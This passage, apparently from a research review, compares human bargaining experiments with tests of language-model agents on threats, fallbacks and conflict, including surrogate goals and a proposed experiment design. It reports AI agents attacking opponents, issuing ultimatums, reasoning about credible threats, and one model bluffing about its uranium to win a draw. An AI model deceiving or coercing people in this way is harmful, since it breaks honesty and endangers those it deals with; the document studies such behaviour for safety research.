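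Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2017) conclude that how much a proposed split matters depends on the balance of power. A proposal cut the rate of conflict by 17 percentage points when strengths were very unequal, and raised it by about 7 when they were nearly equal. An agreed baseline might likewise be most useful between unequal parties, but only if the stronger one would not do better by fighting.

### A threat that also hurts the person making it

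In the other two versions of Heinicke and colleagues' game, one player, B, had a "nuclear option". If talks failed, B could reduce A's payoff to 0, but doing so also reduced B's own to 9. The option was always available in one version, while in the other B first had to activate it, and A could see if B did so during the talks. Players changed partners every round and A didn't learn whether B had used the option until the end of the experiment, so B had nothing to gain by using it.

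This tests whether a threat works without the binding commitment that Nash assumed. If B were bound to use the nuclear option when no deal was reached, the disagreement point would be (0, 9) and the Nash solution would give B 54.5 tokens whatever the regular fallbacks were. If everyone were selfish and B were not bound, the option would change nothing. The table compares these predictions with the average change from the baseline version, for cases where a deal created gains.

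| Regular fallbacks, A and B | B's predicted gain from a binding threat | B's change, option always available | B's change, visible activation | A's change, visible activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 30 | 19.5 | 1.8 | 6.7 | −9.8 |
| 40, 30 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 1.7 | −3.7 |
| 30, 30 | 4.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −2.3 |
| 30, 40 | 0 | −1.1 | −3.2 | −0.8 |
| 30, 60 | 0 | −2.0 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

The last two predictions are zero because B would lose more than A from an attack and so would not threaten one. The pattern fits the earlier calculation of when a threat benefits the party making it, but the gains are far smaller than a binding threat would bring.

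Across all eleven pairs of fallbacks, the always-available option lowered A's average earnings by 2.5 tokens and B's by about 0.6, though B's loss was too small to distinguish from zero. Visible activation didn't raise B's average earnings either, but it did put pressure on A, whose offers rose by about 8 tokens after B activated the option.

B got better terms in the deals it made, but losses elsewhere offset the gain. Although 85 per cent of B players never used the option, about a tenth of failed talks ended with its use. The most common reasons they gave for using it were retaliation (29 per cent), curiosity (26 per cent) and anger (22 per cent). People had expected B to use it more often, after about 17 per cent of failed talks when it was always available and 24 per cent when B had to activate it.

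The option also led people to make bad deals. In some rounds the fallbacks added up to more than the 100 tokens being divided, so the pair would have done better by not agreeing. The agreement rate in these rounds rose by 10 percentage points when the option was always available and by 24 when B had to activate it. A was in effect paying not to be attacked, and would have had no reason to pay if A's fallback had been secure.

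### Spending on defence

In *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, Clarke and Sopher (2017) tested whether people divert resources from production when they expect to bargain under the threat of a fight. They had 107 undergraduates at Rutgers University play twelve rounds. In some pairs, both players started with 5 units, and in others, one started with 7 and the other with 3. Each player decided how many units to put into defence. The rest went into a common pool, to which the experimenters added one unit as the gain from trade.

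The players then made demands on the pool. If the demands were too large, each could concede to the other. If neither did, a random draw gave one of them the whole pool. In the simpler version of the game, a player's chance of winning the draw equalled their share of all the units put into defence, so a player with no defence was certain to lose to anyone who had some.

Clarke and Sopher conclude that most people over-invested in defence, but the averages give this only limited support. In the simpler version, a player who cares only about expected earnings should spend 3 units. Players who started with 5 spent 3.33 on average, and the difference from 3 is not statistically significant. Those who started with 7 spent 4.38, while those who started with 3 spent only 2.12.

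In the other version, a small lead in defence improved the odds more sharply, with a single extra unit giving a 73 per cent chance of winning. Players who started with 5 units were predicted to spend 4 but spent 3.28. Players who started with 7 were also predicted to spend 4 but spent 4.60. So mainly the richer players over-invested, by almost half in the simpler version and by 15 per cent in this one.

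The incentives themselves led to waste. Two players who started with 5 units each and spent 3.33 on defence left a pool of about 4.3 units, or roughly 2.2 each. Both would have had more than twice as much if they could have kept their own 5 units. Clarke and Sopher point out that players would have done much better by staying apart, but the rules didn't allow it, so their experiment can't show whether people would keep arming if they didn't need to.

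The richer player would have had more reason to want such an option. If both players in an unequal pair spent the predicted 3 units, each could expect 2.5 from the pool. Going home would have raised this to 7 for the richer player and 3 for the poorer one. Given what the players actually spent, the poorer one could expect only about 1.5, so a guarantee would have been worth more to that player than the theory suggests.

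Players avoided the draw in 40 per cent of rounds, although the theory predicted that they never would. This is weaker evidence of a preference for peace than it seems. The players had already paid for their defences and the draw destroyed nothing, so on average they lost nothing by fighting. The prediction also depends partly on a rule that demands had to be whole numbers. With a pool of 5, each player expects 2.5 from the draw and so demands 3, and the two demands can't both be met.

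### Whether a peaceful fallback reduces conflict

None of these five experiments directly compared a non-interference fallback with a fight while holding the gains from agreement fixed. Heinicke and colleagues came closest, because the sum to be divided and the regular fallbacks were the same with and without the nuclear option. But only one player had the option and could choose whether to use it, so they compared a secure fallback with one that the other side might destroy. Any destruction also increased the pair's loss from failing to agree.

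These results give some evidence on the earlier worry that people will hold out more often if failure is mild. Where a deal created gains, talks did not fail more often with the secure fallback. Agreement rates were 1 to 2 percentage points higher without the nuclear option, although differences this small could easily be due to chance. With equal fallbacks of 30, people already agreed 95 per cent of the time, so fear could have raised the rate only slightly.

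Comparisons between experiments seem to favour peaceful fallbacks more strongly. Only 5 per cent of talks failed when the fallback was peaceful, compared with 27 per cent when nearly equal players in Munich made free demands and about a quarter in Virginia. The gains from agreement were similar, at 40 to 50 per cent of the total. But the gap might exist only because pairs with peaceful fallbacks had a minute to exchange offers, while each player in Munich made a single demand without knowing the other's.

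A better test would have two groups use the same bargaining procedure. If talks failed, people in one group would keep their own holdings, while those in the other would enter a fight with the same average payoffs. A further version could let people buy weapons before bargaining, which would show whether a secure fallback stops them from arming.

### What may not carry over to AI systems

The half-strength response to fallbacks is probably one of the results less likely to transfer to AI systems. If it comes from concern for the other person or an attachment to equal splits, an AI system that cared only about its own payoff would respond fully. It would then gain about twice as much as people do from threats, larger holdings and weapons. If the weak response comes from mistakes, as the Virginia results suggest it might, any system that makes similar mistakes could show it, but it would shrink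 as the system became more accurate. AI systems trained on human writing might also have learned to favour equal splits, but further training to win negotiations could change this.

Concluding from the nuclear option that threats don't benefit those who make them would be even riskier. The people who used it were often angry, vengeful or curious, and their opponents made concessions partly because they feared someone would use it for such reasons. A system without these motives would have no reason to carry out the threat, so its threat would not be credible unless it could bind itself. With a verifiable commitment, it could demand the full 19.5 tokens in the case where people gained at most 6.7.

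Some of the peaceful behaviour may also come from human traits. In Munich, stronger players often accepted less than they could expect from a fight. At Rutgers, some players conceded for less than the draw was worth on average. Clarke and Sopher couldn't tell whether generosity or risk aversion was responsible, and players' choices in a separate lottery task didn't predict how they bargained. An AI system with neither trait would fight in both situations, so a baseline that gives the stronger side less than it could expect from fighting may be more dangerous between AI systems than it was between students.

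The failures of free bargaining in Munich are more likely to carry over to AI systems, because two parties can make incompatible demands without caring about fairness if neither knows what the other will insist on. The spending on defence at Rutgers is also more likely to carry over, since an undefended player could lose everything and players with equal resources spent roughly what self-interest predicts.

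In both of those experiments, the players also swapped positions. Herbst and colleagues redrew the stronger and weaker roles every round, so someone who accepted a small share in one round might be the stronger player in the next. An AI system that is weaker than its rival may have no chance of becoming the stronger one later.

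## Tests on AI agents

Researchers have started to run bargaining and conflict experiments on AI agents built from language models. Unlike the experiments with people, these provide direct evidence about AI, but the results vary a lot with the model and the wording of its instructions.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that someone gives an AI agent so that others can threaten that goal instead of what the person cares about. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, describe a case where Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Suppose Bob has made his agent care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about stopping the adverts. Alice can then threaten to burn the money, and the agent is as likely to give in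 as before. If it refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

In the earlier example, where A and B can each spend 5 units on an attack, mutual threats lead to a threat point of (15, −5) and a split of 60/40. If each side's agent instead treats the other's burning of 5 units as if it were the real attack, the agents still settle on 60/40. But if talks fail, each side only burns 5 of its own units, which leaves A with 25 and B with 15. Surrogate goals, a kind of safe Pareto improvement, can therefore bring the outcome of failed talks close to the non-interference outcome of (30, 20) without changing the split that threats produce.

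This works only if the agent responds to both kinds of threat in the same way, which the study tested. Oesterheld and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one scenario, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a place in its online directory. In one version, it threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about him, and in another, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money to bake pineapple pizzas. The model could only give in or refuse, and the researchers collected 20 responses to each threat.

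In early trials, some models seemed never to give in to threats, which would have made the test trivial. Others, including strong models, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore wrote instructions that produced a mix of responses and discouraged models from giving in to pointless threats. The experiment can show whether a method preserves a model's response to threats, but not how often models would give in without those instructions.

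The tests compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. Another was to fine-tune GPT-3.5 on examples in which it answered threats to burn money as it would answer ordinary threats. The third, scaffolding, used three separate model calls to detect a threat to burn money, rewrite it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and respond to the rewritten version. The last method used the same scaffolding but added fine-tuning for the rewriting step.

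With scaffolding, the prompt for the call that decides whether to give in omits the fact that the actual threat was harmless. If the prompt included it, the model might refuse more often, which would give the threatener a reason to go back to threatening real harm.

The researchers also wrote 1,216 situations in which nobody was making a threat but an agent could stop money from burning. An agent that took its new goal too far might, for example, campaign against an art installation that involved burning banknotes.

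| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Change in behaviour when nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much worse | Just over 5 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning, over 10 without |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points when combined with the prompt |
| Scaffolding | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on general ability tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, but GPT-4's scores stayed about the same. Scaffolding had the fewest side effects, since a question that contains no threat to burn money goes to the model unchanged. Its main failure was with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that the researchers got results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

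These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may well follow a simple prompt better. A more serious limitation is that no agent in the experiment chose which threat to make. A surrogate goal protects Bob only if Alice believes in it and decides to burn money, and she has no reason to prefer that if his agent responds to both threats the same way. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats, but they didn't test this. Real targets can also do more than give in or refuse. Bob might answer hostile adverts with favourable ones, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

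### Do deals follow the fallbacks?

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had pairs of agents bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap. Without a deal, the seller could sell on the open market at one price and the buyer could buy there at a higher price. The Nash solution is halfway between these two prices. The experimenters drew new prices for each negotiation and tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, each bargaining with a copy of itself.

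When both agents knew both fallback prices, nearly every pair reached a deal, and each model's average price differed from the halfway point between them by no more than 7 per cent of the surplus. This doesn't show that the agents responded to their fallbacks, even though it looks like a close fit with the theory. The seller's fallback price always came from the lower half of a range and the buyer's from the upper half, so a pair that ignored both and always traded at the middle of the range would also have been close to the halfway point on average. A better test would be whether agreed prices were higher in negotiations with higher fallback prices.

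In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of each side's alternative more directly, but they tested only four small OpenAI models that are now out of date. The agents negotiated the price of a house, with a seller's minimum of $225,000 and a buyer's maximum of $235,000. When the prompt included details of the house, GPT-4.1-nano's median price was $235,000 whether the seller's position was strong or weak, and GPT-4o-mini's was $225,000 in both cases. With o4-mini, the price was $226,300 when the seller was strong and $235,000 when the seller was weak, the opposite of what bargaining theory predicts. People respond to their alternatives about half as much as the theory predicts, but these models showed no consistent response. The scenarios changed time pressure along with the alternatives, so the study can't separate the two effects.

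Better information didn't help Miceli-Barone and colleagues' agents either. When only one agent knew both prices, the other got 58 to 70 per cent of the surplus, because the informed agent tended to concede towards its opponent's ambitious offers. An agent that reasoned about the other side's fallback should have benefited from knowing it.

This behaviour changed considerably when the researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, to train Qwen3-8B to maximise its own profit. Training the buyer lowered prices by about 45 per cent of the surplus when only the buyer knew both fallbacks. With one training method, the seller learned to push the average price above what the untrained buyer would have paid on the open market. The buyer's fallback therefore didn't protect it from doing worse than it would have with no deal.

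In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) found that fallbacks did work as a minimum. Three copies of Qwen3-Next-80B represented groups that had to agree unanimously on one of four plans or receive known fallback payoffs. Across 120 votes, they rejected all 83 offers that would have left a group below its fallback and accepted all 37 that benefited everyone. But each representative saw its offer next to its fallback, and Ali had chosen this model partly because it passed a test of such votes.

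Still, only 6 of 60 games ended in agreement, even though two of the four plans would have benefited everyone. The proposer usually offered the plan that was best for its own group but left another group worse off than the fallback. When the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, 31 games ended in agreement. If other agents bargain this badly, what happens after talks fail will matter much more than in models where the parties always reach a deal.

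### Attacking or leaving alone

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) gave pairs of agents a repeated choice between doing nothing and attacking, which ended the game. The agents faced the dilemma of Fearon's gunslingers. Their instructions ranked the outcomes without giving numbers. The best was to attack an agent that did nothing, followed by mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacked.

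The table shows how many games ended in an attack, with 20 games for each model in each condition.

| Model | Unknown length | Unknown length, with messages | Known to last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 90% | 100% |
| Gemini | 90% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 30% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| All | 65% | 42.5% | 100% |

In the first condition, 51 of the 52 attacks came in the opening round. GPT-5 explained one of its attacks as a guaranteed way to avoid the worst payoff, which is the reasoning behind a security level. Non-binding messages reduced attacks. In some games, GPT-5 proposed that each side give one round's notice before attacking.

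Every game could last at most ten rounds, so the last condition changed only what the agents knew. An agent that knows when the game will end can work out that it gains by attacking in the last round, then in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Sonnet's jump from 0 to 100 per cent suggests that it responded to the structure of the game and wasn't just restrained by habit. But this backward reasoning is standard in game theory textbooks, so the models may have recognised the problem without working it out.

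The gap between Sonnet and GPT-5 in the first condition probably comes from training, since both had the same instructions. It is hard to say whether attacking or waiting was the better play, because the ranking doesn't show how much an attack gains or whether payoffs add up over the rounds.

Small changes in wording may also affect how agents behave. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed two agents with little energy in a simulated world without food. Each could kill the other and take its energy, share its own, or leave the other alone. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash in 50 per cent, and the other five models never did. When the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's rate fell to 16.7 per cent.

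Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as evidence of a survival instinct, but this interpretation is hard to reconcile with such a large effect from one sentence. The effect is also uncertain. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each condition had only six trials. A difference as large as five attacks versus one would then arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time, even if the sentence had no effect.

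*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) comes closest to testing whether AI agents arm themselves. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, played 54 matches of a war game in which they could build missile silos, gather uranium in secret and send each other threats and offers. They built 112 silos, and 46 matches ended with a nuclear launch. Opponents accepted only 3 of 59 ultimatums and 1 of 14 peace offers.

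The scoring explains much of this apparent aggression. A win was worth 3 points, a loss nothing, and peace 1 point for each side. Fighting on at even odds was worth 1.5 points on average, and peace was the better choice only if an agent's chance of winning was below a third. Surrendering to an ultimatum earned half a point, so it made sense only if that chance was below a sixth. The instructions also opened by naming two ways to win. The refusals are therefore weak evidence of what these models would do if both sides could gain by leaving each other alone.

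The only peace agreement followed a bluff. DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2 that it had 25 units of uranium, enough to launch, when it had only 24. GLM 5.2 judged the threat credible and accepted a draw.

### A direct comparison

None of these studies changes what happens if talks fail while keeping the agents and the gains from agreement the same. An experiment could do this with the earlier holdings of 30 for A and 20 for B, and a joint output of 100 that they can divide freely. Before the talks, each agent also receives 10 units, which it can keep or spend on weapons. The agents then bargain under one of three conditions.

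| Condition | What happens if talks fail | Average payoffs without weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced non-interference | Each keeps its holdings, and the software blocks attacks | 30, 20 |
| Unenforced non-interference | Each keeps its holdings unless one pays 5 units to start a fight | 30, 20 if neither attacks |
| Conflict | The software starts a fight for all 50 units, which A wins 60 per cent of the time | 30, 20 |

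The fight is the same in the last two conditions, and each unit of weapons raises its owner's chance of winning by 3 percentage points. If nobody arms or attacks, an agreement creates 50 additional units and the Nash solution is 55/45 in every condition. Any differences in the results would therefore come from weapons, attacks or how the agents view different kinds of failure.

Weapons are useless under enforced non-interference, so an agent that still bought them would be following a habit or a cue in the prompt. In the conflict condition, each unit of weapons costs 1 and raises its owner's share under the Nash solution by 1.5. Both agents therefore have reason to spend all 10 units, but if they do, their weapons cancel out and the split stays at 55/45.

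The unenforced condition tests whether non-interference is credible. With equal weapons, an attack would leave A with 25 on average and B with 15, so both should leave without attacking. An agent with at least four more units of weapons than the other would do better by attacking. The experiment could therefore show whether agents arm to threaten, to deter or not at all.

Two further versions would leave out weapons. In one, either agent could strike before the talks ended, and striking first would add 20 percentage points to its chance of winning. A would get 35 by striking first and B would get 25, more than either would get by leaving peacefully without a deal but less than it would get from a 55/45 deal. The other version would change the holdings to 40 and 10 and A's chance of winning to 80 per cent. The Nash solution would then be 65/35, so the change in the actual split would show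 how closely the agents follow the disagreement point.

Researchers would record threats in the messages, spending on weapons, attacks before and after talks failed, and the final split. They should repeat each condition with neutral names for the actions and with pairs of different models, since copies of one model may coordinate more easily. About 100 negotiations per condition would usually be enough to detect a 20-percentage-point difference in the rate of attacks. Some agents should be trained to maximise profit, because such training had a large effect on prices in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' study.
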